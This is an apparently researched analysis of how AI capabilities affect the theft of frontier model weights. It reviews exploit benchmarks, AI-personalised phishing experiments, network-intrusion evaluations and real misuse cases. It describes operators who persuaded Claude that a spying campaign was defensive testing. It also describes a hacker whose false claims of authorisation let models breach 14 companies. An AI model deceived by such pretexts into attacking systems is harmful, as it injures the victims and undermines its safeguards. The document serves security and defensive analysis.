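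The size of this jump depends on the stage of the work. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), separates writing exploits from finding flaws. For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only two or three months ahead. Some people had seen no difference between the two models, partly because several of the first comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

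The gain in finding flaws was unclear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching. In curl, heavily audited software for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools, though those tools had already searched curl, so there may have been little left to find.

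Epoch thought the practical gain in discovery probably came from confirming flaws. A model that can write an exploit can prove that a flaw is real, which saves people from chasing false alarms. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that early users still needed people to direct these models and check their results.

AI's improvement at exploiting software flaws matters more to a thief than the uncertainty about how much it helps find them. A thief needs only one flaw, but must have a working exploit for it. A software vendor wants to find every flaw, and can repair them without writing exploits.

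Recent models have improved much more at writing exploits than at finding and repairing bugs. In November 2026, the top three models on Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which tests finding and repairing bugs, scored between 78 and 80 percent at about $1 to $5 per test. GPT-5.6 Sol, from an earlier generation, scored 76 percent.

In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra its first model with "Critical" hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can, for example, find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected systems without human help. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes the main tests, in which Astra received the target's source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents (helper copies that work in parallel). Human experts checked the results but could not suggest ideas.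 Astra took 29 hours to build an exploit chain that escaped a browser's sandbox. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also exploited new flaws in an operating system with extra protections, going from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, is less informative because the model was given the flaws and their fixes, and might have seen some of them in training. In one task it failed with the assigned flaw and used another that it remembered. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws published between June and August 2026, on which Astra scored 39 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5 percent.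 The two tests are scored differently, so the drop from 100 to 39 doesn't measure how much Astra had memorised, but the second score is still the better guide to how it handles an unfamiliar flaw.

Irregular tested Astra on current software and devices with no planted flaws. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra found a flaw in a widely used database server, present even in the latest version, that would let an attacker who can reach the server over the network run commands on it. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group or succeeded against a fully hardened target.

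That last result seems to conflict with OpenAI's, but the two companies used different targets, and OpenAI's experts set Astra to work on just a few systems with a great deal of computing. Breaking the best-protected software may therefore partly require more computing. If so, a thief would still need money, but would spend it on processors instead of scarce experts.

The clearest failure came in a July 2026 test by the security company ZeroPath, described in *Introducing CatastropheBench* (2026). GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 tried to find a zero-day that would let them take control of important internet software remotely. The targets were the latest versions of seven programs, including Firefox and the web server nginx, and 2010 and 2015 versions of six of them. Both models scored zero, even on the old software.

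The lack of successes is weaker evidence than it looks. Each model had 19 runs, apparently one per target, and a model with a 14 percent chance of success per run would still fail all 19 about 6 percent of the time. Opus 5 refused ten of its runs, and a model with a 25 percent chance would fail the other nine about 8 percent of the time. The test also predates Astra, whose browser chain and database exploit resemble what ZeroPath was looking for. OpenAI and Irregular have withheld the product names, so outsiders can't tell whether either would have counted as a success.

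Low success rates also matter less here than on most routes, because a thief can search a private copy of nginx a thousand times without alerting anyone, whereas each deceptive email sent to a company gives its security team another chance to notice. The formula for repeated attempts therefore works fairly well for this stage, although it overstates the chances against a single watchful victim. At a 1 percent chance per run, 100 independent runs would give a 63 percent chance of at least one working exploit. The runs are not fully independent, because they use the same model to search the same code, but the thief can vary the instructions or switch models.

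Would-be thieves must also get access to a capable model. At launch, Astra refused even to write a demonstration exploit, and OpenAI limited the model's advanced hacking abilities to approved testers. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to bypass safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the need for access is a temporary obstacle. In July, Epoch AI cited estimates that GLM 5.2, a model anyone can download, had hacking abilities between those of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which had come out four to seven months earlier. Opus 4.6 is one of the models that solved RAND's challenges.

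### A standing stock of zero-days

A state with a large stock of zero-days can choose those that fit a victim's software and replace any that stop working. Building such a stock used to take a large team or years of purchases. RAND gave criminal syndicates only a 2 on this method.

An exploit also used to stay useful for years. The 2017 RAND study found that a zero-day stayed secret for about seven years on average, and that two hackers were unlikely to find the same one. In 2025, DeSombre Bernsen reported that it had become more common for several parties to find the same flaw, so governments could almost never be sure that an exploit was theirs alone. AI probably makes such overlaps more common. Mozilla reported that one AI model had found 271 of the 423 security bugs fixed in a single version of Firefox. Those fixes disabled any exploits that states had built on the same bugs.

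AI therefore makes a stockpile of exploits easier to build, but also makes the exploits useless sooner. IAPS suggests that states with enough computing power could stop stockpiling and run specialised AI systems to find flaws on demand in the software that a particular target uses. A syndicate could do the same on a smaller scale. This would raise its score for a different reason than RAND had in mind, because the syndicate could produce zero-days itself and would not need a collection. It would then be limited by the cost of computing and by access to a strong model, but the money needed is much less than the market price of a large collection of exploits.

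### Flaws in machine-learning software

AI developers run their models on specialised software that spreads the calculations over many processors and passes requests in and out. RAND gave finding a flaw in this software the same scores as finding any other zero-day, except for OC4. The location of the flaw matters more to a thief than these scores, because this software has to handle the weights to run the model, whereas a flaw in a browser may lead only to an employee's laptop.

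There is little public evidence on this route. None of CatastropheBench's seven programs is machine-learning software, and OpenAI's tests targeted browsers and operating systems. The case for high exposure is that finding flaws in machine-learning software is the same work as finding them in other software, and much of it is open source, so anyone can search it in private. In a related route, an input to the model causes malicious code to run on the machines that serve it. RAND scored that route higher for weak attackers, at 2 for amateurs and 3 for lone professionals.

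At SL3 and above, RAND recommends that any program with access to the weights contain as little outside code as possible. This leaves a thief less code to search for flaws, however capable the thief's AI is.

### Targets that do not fight back

Most of these tests used passive targets, with nobody watching for an intruder. Sperisen and colleagues argue that such tests are becoming too easy to be useful, and that future tests need human defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Tests with human defenders are much more expensive to run, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

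A passive target is a reasonable stand-in for the first two stages and most of the third, because a real attacker also does that work in private. It is a poor stand-in for using the exploit on the victim, which is where Astra improved least. In Irregular's narrower tasks, Astra succeeded at finding and exploiting flaws 100 percent of the time, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but at avoiding security and monitoring tools the two models scored 52 and 51 percent. An attacker who is noticed using a zero-day may lose both access and the exploit.

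The Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 is the best evidence from real systems. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased OpenAI model used at least three previously unknown flaws in the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face. Nobody had planted those flaws for a test, so the intrusion shows that AI can find and exploit unknown flaws on the live networks of AI companies. A frontier developer's weight storage should have far stronger protection than its test systems, so the intrusion doesn't show that AI could break into that storage as easily.

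### From a flaw to the weights

Most of the flaws AI has found are in common products such as browsers, phones and databases. RAND counts an exploit as a success only if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. Running code on a random company device with no useful permissions doesn't count. A thief who exploited an employee's browser would still have to move from that computer to the machines that hold the weights and copy out a very large amount of data.

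A thief may also be unable to study the software nearest the weights in private. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of its targets, and a thief can get the source code of open-source programs too. For commercial products, a thief can buy a copy and reverse-engineer it, which AI now does well. Astra solved 88 percent of the tasks in a test of understanding programs without their source code, up from 56 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a developer's internal software may run only on its own servers, in which case a thief would have to steal a copy first or probe it from outside, where each attempt risks detection.

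At its higher security levels, RAND already assumes that attackers have zero-days and calls for independent layers of protection: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Suppose an attacker needs a separate software flaw for each layer and has a 50 percent chance of finding each one. The attacker then gets through four layers about 6 percent of the time and through eight less than half a percent of the time. If AI raises the chance per layer to 90 percent, those figures become 66 and 43 percent, so adding software layers helps much less.

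From security level 4 (SL4) up, RAND recommends building protection into hardware at the most critical points rather than relying on software alone. One example is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. Even a thief who could exploit every program on those machines would have to wait for the data to come out.

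## Phishing and stolen credentials

An attacker who can log in as an employee does not need a software flaw. Logging in requires credentials, such as a password, an encryption key or the cookie that keeps a browser signed in. RAND lists four ways to get them. An outsider can gain a first login by deceiving staff (social engineering), guessing passwords or finding credentials that someone has left exposed. The fourth way, using one stolen account to reach others, comes later in a break-in.

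A syndicate already scored 5 for deceiving staff in 2024, so any uplift from AI would show mainly among weaker attackers. Amateurs scored 3 for deceiving staff and for using exposed credentials, and lower for cracking passwords. The scores assume the victim uses ordinary multifactor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in.

### The work in a deception, and the rest

Phishing means sending a deceptive message to obtain a login or start an intrusion, and spear phishing tailors the message to one person. Tailoring requires researching the target, writing a message that fits, and keeping up the conversation if the target replies. Language models can do all of this. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) found that 10 to 15 public posts were enough for a model to tailor a message.

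AI can imitate a colleague's tone, but it cannot make a message come from the colleague's real account or give a stranger the trust the target has in a longtime supplier. The attacker also needs the target's login to work for someone else on a different computer, which depends on how the employer has set up its logins.

*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personal details make phishing messages more persuasive. The researchers asked 180 US workers for their job, their duties, a coworker's name and a shared project. OpenAI's GPT-4o then used this information to write eight phishing messages for each person, at four levels of personal detail. Each added level raised the odds that people said they would open the link by 28 percent, roughly doubling them from the lowest level to the highest. Among people who would not click, fewer said they would report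 the more detailed messages and more said they would just delete them. Fewer reports help an attacker, because a report can warn others.

These are stated intentions from people who knew that every message was fake. The participants had also supplied the coworker and project used in the messages. An outsider would have to find this information, and wrong or vague details made people suspicious.

### A field experiment with 7,741 university staff

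The best evidence on real behaviour comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent phishing emails to 7,741 staff of a German university as part of its regular security training. They started with only email addresses, and a web search found public information linked to 4,010 of the addresses.

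Small AI models running on a single graphics processor wrote to 3,310 of these people. For each person, the models read the top five search results, wrote a profile, picked a plausible sender and composed a message. A senior researcher with phishing expertise wrote to another 100 people using the same information and senders, with five minutes per person for reading and two for writing. Everyone else got either a generic password-reset notice written by people or a generic survey invitation written by GPT-4o. The links led to a training page, and the researchers counted the clicks.

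| Message | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people or AI | 3,653 | 144 | 3.9% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a human expert | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

(The published 10.0 percent divides the clicks by messages sent. Dividing by messages delivered, as in the other rows, gives 10.4 percent.)

Each AI message cost about $0.03 and took 45 seconds. Generic messages written by a model did not clearly work better or worse than those written by a person, so the gain came from personalising the message rather than from better prose.

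Czybik and colleagues report that AI-personalised phishing messages had 2.74 times the click rate of generic ones, but part of that gap comes from differences between the recipients. Everyone who got a personalised message had some public information online, while most people who got a generic one had none. The researchers also sent generic messages to 600 people who did have public information. Of the 547 messages that arrived, 32 drew a click, or 5.9 percent. The click rate for AI-personalised messages was about 1.8 times as high as that, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

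Other features of the experiment probably made the AI look weaker than it would be in a real attack. The university had told staff a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming. The models had at most 14 billion weights, small enough for an attacker to run in private, and ChatGPT produced better profiles in a small side trial. On the other hand, academics routinely get conference invitations from strangers, and staff at an AI company may be less used to them.

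The people with the most public information clicked least often, at 6.3 percent, compared with more than 12 percent for those with less. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles until the messages contained little about the person, but they used the few facts in short profiles directly. A stronger model might well not have this problem, so the result is only weak evidence that well-known AI researchers are less vulnerable to phishing.

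### Does AI match a human expert?

The expert did far better than the AI in that experiment. With only 99 messages delivered, the expert's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 34 percent, but even 17 percent is well above the AI's rate.

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) found that fully automated AI emails did as well as emails by human experts. The study divided 101 people into four groups, and each of these two kinds of email got clicks from 54 percent of its group. AI emails with some human help got clicks from 56 percent, and ordinary phishing emails from 12 percent.

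The experts in the two studies had different tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, the 2024 preprint of Heiding and colleagues' study, explains that its experts wrote one email, an invitation to a research project, and sent it to all 25 people in their group. Czybik's expert wrote to each person individually. The AI in Heiding's study also wrote a separate email to each person and could draw on that person's recent projects and collaborators. Heiding and colleagues used a much stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their groups of 25 are too small to show that AI and experts did equally well, since the true rates could differ by 20 points or more in either direction.

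The recruits had signed up for a $5 gift card and expected targeted marketing emails, which probably helps explain why so many of them clicked. The German staff had just been told in a briefing to delete anything suspicious.

The two results are compatible. A good 2024 model that tailors its messages to each person can do about as well as an expert who writes for a group, while a small model does worse than an expert who tailors each message. Neither study compared a 2026 frontier model with an expert who tailors each message. The gap between models and these experts has probably narrowed, but the studies can't show by how much.

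### Fifty targets

An attacker who wants a way into a company may need only one person to click. If each target clicks with probability *c*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one click among *n* targets is

1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*

The table applies this to the three click rates from the field experiment.

| Number of targets | Generic (3.9%) | AI-personalised (10.0%) | Human-personalised (24.2%) |
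|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| 3 | 11% | 27% | 56% |
| 20 | 55% | 88% | 99.6% |
| 50 | 86% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

With 50 targets, a generic message has an 86 percent chance of getting at least one click. AI raises that to 99.5 percent, a small gain for a route thought to depend heavily on writing. At the 5.9 percent click rate for people with public information, the generic message would reach 95 percent, and AI would add even less.

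AI doesn't save much money here either. An expert who spends seven minutes on each message can write 50 personal messages in under six hours. Even at the $500,000 salary that Google DeepMind's researchers assumed in their cost survey, that work would cost about $1,500, compared with $1.50 for the AI. A syndicate with $1 million would hardly notice the difference, and its expert would get more clicks. For an amateur, $1,500 is more than the whole budget, and the amateur may not know such an expert.

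AI helps most when the list of targets is short. If only three people have access worth stealing, AI personalisation raises the chance of a click from 11 to 27 percent. Some experts RAND consulted wanted developers to cut the number of people with authorised access to the weights to the low tens. The upper rows of the table would then apply to a thief who needs to phish one of those people. AI also lets an attacker send fewer messages, which gives staff fewer opportunities to report one. An 86 percent chance of a click takes 50 generic messages but only 19 AI-personalised ones.

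As with other repeated attempts on one victim, the true chances are lower than the formula gives. If one alert employee reports a generic message, the security team can delete it from every inbox. Personalised messages are harder to remove this way, though Czybik and colleagues noted that a filter could have detected the sender names they reused.

Filters could also improve. The university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 messages when the researchers tested it. When Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 381 emails, it caught 97 percent of the phishing with no false alarms. If that held in practice, only one or two of the 50 messages would get through. But only 18 of the 381 emails were legitimate, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15 percent, which would make the filter unusable in an office. An attacker could also run each message past the same model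 before sending it.

### From a click to a usable login

For an attacker to log in, an employee who clicks a phishing link must also type a password into the fake page and, at most technology companies, provide a second factor such as a six-digit code or a tap on a phone prompt. These common second factors offer limited protection, because a fake page can pass them on to the real site while they are still valid. RAND cites a report of a criminal service that gets past multifactor authentication for $400 a month, which is within an amateur's budget.

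The field experiment counted only clicks, but suppose, for illustration, that half of the people who click go on to give up a working login. With 50 targets, the chance of getting at least one login is then 63 percent for the generic message and 92 percent for the AI-personalised one. AI raises the chance of at least one login more than the chance of at least one click, because people drop out at each further step, which leaves the generic attacker with fewer opportunities.

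A hardware security key stops the attack at this step. The key is a small device that stores a different secret number for each website it is registered with, and these numbers never leave it. When the employee logs in, the site sends a random challenge, and the browser passes it to the key along with the address of the open page. The key signs an answer that is valid only for that address. On a fake page the address is wrong, so the key cannot produce an answer that the real site would accept. Even an employee who fully believes the phishing message has nothing useful to hand over, and better AI writing doesn't help the attacker because it cannot change the address that the browser reports.

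RAND recommends security keys for sensitive interactions with the weights from SL2 up. With device checks, the company's servers accept logins only from computers it has approved and can recognise, so a thief with a working password and code would also need one of those computers. At SL3, RAND calls for enforcing security rules on every device that joins the network, and at SL4 it calls for making secure hardware a condition of access.

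These protections work only for the accounts that have them. If a company gives security keys to everyone except 20 people and attackers phish all 20, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of them clicks, at the AI click rate. Older ways of logging in can also lack these protections. RAND describes how attackers got into the software company Citrix by trying common passwords on an old email interface.

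Security keys also don't protect a computer that the thief already controls. If a phishing link exploits a browser flaw instead of asking for a password, the thief can act through the employee's machine, which is already logged in and passes the device check. Operation Aurora, the theft of trade secrets from Google and other US companies, began with targeted phishing. This kind of attack needs a working exploit, which AI has made much easier to get.

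### Lost keys and telephone calls

People lose their security keys, so companies need a way to let them back in. RAND warns that these recovery procedures often get less attention than the main login and are less secure. A thief who can't phish an employee can phone the help desk and pretend to be one. In 2022, an intruder at Uber persuaded a user of an authentication app to approve access, and Lapsus$, a loosely organised group which included teenagers, used similar methods to get into Microsoft, Nvidia and others.

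Telephone fraud used to need a person for every call. *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,100 US adults, who heard recordings or read transcripts of scam calls made with AI voices or by people. Overall compliance was 16.5 percent across five types of scam. When the scam involved a relative who seemed to be in trouble, up to 36 percent said they would or might comply. Some AI voices were about as persuasive as human ones. The researchers calculated that such calls lose money when made by people earning US wages but can be profitable when made with several of the AI models.

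The 16.5 percent is not a success rate for real calls. Nobody in the survey had to decide anything under pressure, and a recording cannot answer a suspicious question. People may also be more or less cautious in a survey than on the phone, so the real rate could be higher or lower. A help-desk worker who follows a procedure is also in a different position from someone who thinks a relative needs money. The finding about costs probably carries over better, since a thief could afford to call many employees and practise the conversation beforehand.

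A help desk can avoid relying on how persuasive a caller is, for example by requiring the employee to appear in person or a manager to confirm the request through a separate channel. RAND rules out key recovery entirely at SL5.

Some of the most useful targets may be people in legal or operations departments rather than engineers. The experts RAND interviewed warned that these people sometimes hold emergency access that bypasses several layers of protection, and that staff in some of these departments know little about technology.

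### Guessed and exposed credentials

Password cracking was cheap before AI. RAND reports that 6 percent of all passwords are among the 1,000 most common and 54 percent among the top 10 million, and that software can work through such lists for a few dollars at most. The attack needs little skilled labour, so AI can do little to lower the cost. AI may get better at guessing passwords that people build from names and dates, but a long random password has no pattern to learn. Security keys and device checks also block logins with guessed passwords, just as they do with phished ones.

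Credentials are exposed through people's mistakes, which AI cannot cause but may be able to find. RAND cites figures that 57 percent of employees write passwords on sticky notes, and that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, contain an unprotected secret. Toyota and Microsoft suffered breaches after keys or passwords appeared there. Simple scanners, including one GitHub offers its users for free, already search for such secrets, so AI would probably help mainly by working out what an unfamiliar key opens and whether that access would be useful.

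Many of these exposed secrets belong to programs rather than people. A program running unattended can't touch a security key, so whoever holds its secret can often log in as that program. Developers have to protect these accounts in other ways, such as keeping the secrets in a dedicated management system, which RAND recommends for encryption keys starting at SL2, and giving each program access only to what it needs.

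## Moving through a network and copying the weights out

A stolen login or a working exploit usually gets a thief onto one machine, while the weights are on another, so the thief still has to move through the developer's network. That used to take an experienced team, but AI became much better at it during 2026. The time it takes to copy the weights out, by contrast, depends mainly on how big the files are and how fast data can leave the network.

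### From the first machine to the weights

An intruder first has to learn which machines are on the network, what they do and which accounts can reach them. The account the intruder starts with seldom has enough permissions, so the intruder looks for a way to gain more, such as an administrator's password in an old script. With better credentials, the intruder can log in to another machine and start again from there, which is called lateral movement. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the US consultancy Booz Allen, divides an intrusion into seven stages, the last of which is typically control of the system that manages a company's accounts.

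Someone stealing weights must also find a copy and get it out. A developer probably has several copies, for instance on the servers that handle customer requests, in backups and wherever researchers run experiments, and the thief needs only the least protected one. RAND estimated that a syndicate would have a 40 to 60 percent chance of finding a second, less protected copy of the data it wanted. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, assumed that around 1,000 employees at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic could work with model weights in late 2024. An intruder who took over one of their accounts, or an AI system that the developer had given similar access, could already reach the weights and would mainly need to copy them out.

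Moving through a network and copying the weights out is nearly all skilled work, so AI should be able to help a lot with it. But the work happens on the victim's machines, where a mistake can set off an alarm.

### Why chaining the steps was hard

Many people can do each of these steps, but far fewer can do all of them in a row on a network they have never seen. If an attack has 32 steps and the intruder has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at each, the chance of completing all 32 is 19 percent. With a 99 percent chance at each step, it is 72 percent.

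Real intruders can improve their odds by retrying a failed step or finding a way around it, but only if they notice the failure and understand what caused it, which takes experience. A full operation can take an expert weeks or months, according to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*.

According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, earlier AI models that could write code or analyse a network often failed when they had to put such tasks in order, choose between branches or fix their own errors. Irregular therefore built a test out of complete attack scenarios. In September 2026 it reported an average success rate of 59 percent for GPT-6 Astra on this test, up from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

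### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the same ability on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The network has four sections and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to get through it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack, which has 32 steps and ends with copying sensitive data out of a protected internal database. This is a reasonable stand-in for weight theft, except that the data is small. The model starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the initial break-in.

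Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's April 2026 report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Both models got further when AISI let them run longer, up to the limit of 100 million tokens, so spending more could probably have gotten them somewhat further. A 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85.

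AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, and GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to say with any confidence which model is better. But the newer Mythos Preview also finished 3 of 10 attempts at AISI's other network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment and which no model had completed before. Results in The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* suggest that by the summer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were close to completing The Last Ones routinely.

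Models that anyone can download did worse on the long chain than on short tasks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks, but on The Last Ones it kept pace only up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan.

The network had no defenders or defensive tools, and models were not penalized for actions that would normally trigger an alert. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. The lack of alarms matters a lot because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described current models' attack activity in March 2026 as noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

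### Networks with defences

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Fudan University in China, tested six AI systems on eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines. Some had security software or honeypots, which are decoy machines meant to expose intruders. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex tool, completed 31.7 percent of the tasks that follow a break-in, and 46.3 percent when given a map of the network and hints about its flaws. The systems often failed at long chains of steps, entered honeypots and left signs that could alert defenders. These results fit the NCSC's description from March.

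Booz Allen tested nine American and nine Chinese models on a defended network, giving each one a computer and no supporting software. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that only Claude Mythos gained full control. Booz Allen warned that testing a model alone understates the risk, because a real attacker would add tools and software to coordinate them.

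AISI's hardest test so far is Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The company's corporate, management and research networks have separate account systems. Administrators work from a dedicated computer, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the machines. AISI built the test with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. Unlike The Last Ones, which contains deliberate flaws, Zero Energy has no planted route through it.

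On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate of about 80 percent, but the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck.

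The models received a goal and administrative control of the research network, but no instructions on how to reach the goal. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulations. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both costs are within RAND's $1,000 budget for an amateur.

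Several features made the test easier than a real theft. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so an amateur with an ordinary account would not get the same help. The security software ran automatically, and no human or AI team responded to what it found. Fifteen hours is a long time to go unnoticed when such a team is on duty. The models' task was to recover a credential, and a Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it did not work properly in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, so success or failure there may not predict the outcome at a large company.

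A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the router alone cannot explain the success. The simulated experts in SaferAI's study thought that AI could not cross a network whose parts are properly isolated from each other. Zero Energy does not settle the question, because its parts were not properly isolated.

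Specialists designed this network to be hard to attack, and the national cyber agency helped check it, but its router still had a flaw that nobody intended. A developer's network is much bigger and changes every week, so it probably has such flaws too. Defenders can use the same models to look for them before attackers do. AISI spent two weeks using several frontier models to search a test copy of its own cloud research platform. It found and fixed a setting that let an attacker impersonate other users. The defenders had an advantage over an intruder because they knew how the platform worked and could search it openly.

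### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

Simulations measure what models can do, which may be quite different from what attackers ask them to do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's activity to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue.

| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
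|---|---|
| Developing tools, mostly malicious software | 69% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Moving to other machines in a network | 6.5% |

Most of these people used AI to prepare an attack, and few used it to navigate a victim's network. The balance shifted a little in the second half of the year, when tool development became 12 percent less common, looking up accounts on a victim's systems became 8.9 percent more common, and automated exfiltration became 6.2 percent more common.

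Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the person behind it, how much the model could contribute and how much harm was likely. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Technical skill did not predict the rest of the score well, which suggests that AI was helping unskilled people do risky things.

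These numbers cover only accounts that Anthropic caught and that had enough detail to match against the catalogue. They leave out attackers who escaped notice, used another company's model or ran a downloaded one. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. The scoring also gives heavy weight to lateral movement, so accounts that used AI for it were likely to score high.

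Attackers need help with lateral movement only after they have broken in, and many of these people probably never got that far. The 6.5 percent therefore doesn't show that AI was bad at lateral movement. The study also ended just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it covers a period before any model had finished The Last Ones.

### A spy campaign and a careless hacker

A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 got the highest score in the study, 100 out of 100. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that the group, probably working for the Chinese state, had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work.

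The operators built software around Claude Code that let the model use standard security testing tools, and they convinced it that it was doing defensive testing. Claude then mapped the targets' systems and exploited a flaw in a public web server. Inside, it found databases and administration pages, collected credentials and used them to move through the victim's cloud systems. It adapted to technology that nobody had prepared it for. It also gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records, ready to be copied out.

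People set the strategy, and a person directed the final download. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that the operators kept the most consequential decisions for themselves. Having a person direct the download is sensible, since it can expose the whole operation. But nothing in the account suggests that the model could not have done it, and in The Last Ones models now copy the data out on their own.

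GTG-1002 used about 30 catalogued techniques, no more than many medium-risk accounts used. It differed from them in its software, which let the model carry out one stage after another. AI probably helped this well-funded group more by saving staff and time than by adding new abilities. Such operations have continued, and by mid-August 2026, according to Booz Allen, suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country.

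AI made a bigger difference to a lone hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes the case. OALABS Research, a security research group, obtained the hacker's working files. His instructions were often vague, and the models worked out the rest, researching the victims' systems, looking for flaws, writing exploits and collecting data. He told the models that the work was authorised. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine.

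The models gave the hacker technical skill but did not make him as cautious as a professional. He edited his own CV on a hacked server that he was using for his attacks, which gave OALABS his full name and location. Nobody has reported how many companies he tried and failed to enter, or how good security was at the 14 he entered, so the case gives no success rate. It does show that a person with little skill could start with vague instructions and end up with stolen data from more than a dozen real companies. Uren thinks a model running on the hacker's own computer could now do the same work.

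In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). It said none of the weaknesses exploited were new. Ordinary security would therefore have stopped many of these attacks, and a frontier developer should have better than ordinary security. Zero Energy is the better guide to that kind of target, and only the newest models succeeded there.

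### How long the copying takes

Model weights are much larger than most stolen data. Dean's forecast assumes that a thief would have to move about 2 terabytes a month. By comparison, an important research idea might fit into a kilobyte, a password fits in a text message, and the records that GTG-1002 took could probably leave a network within minutes.

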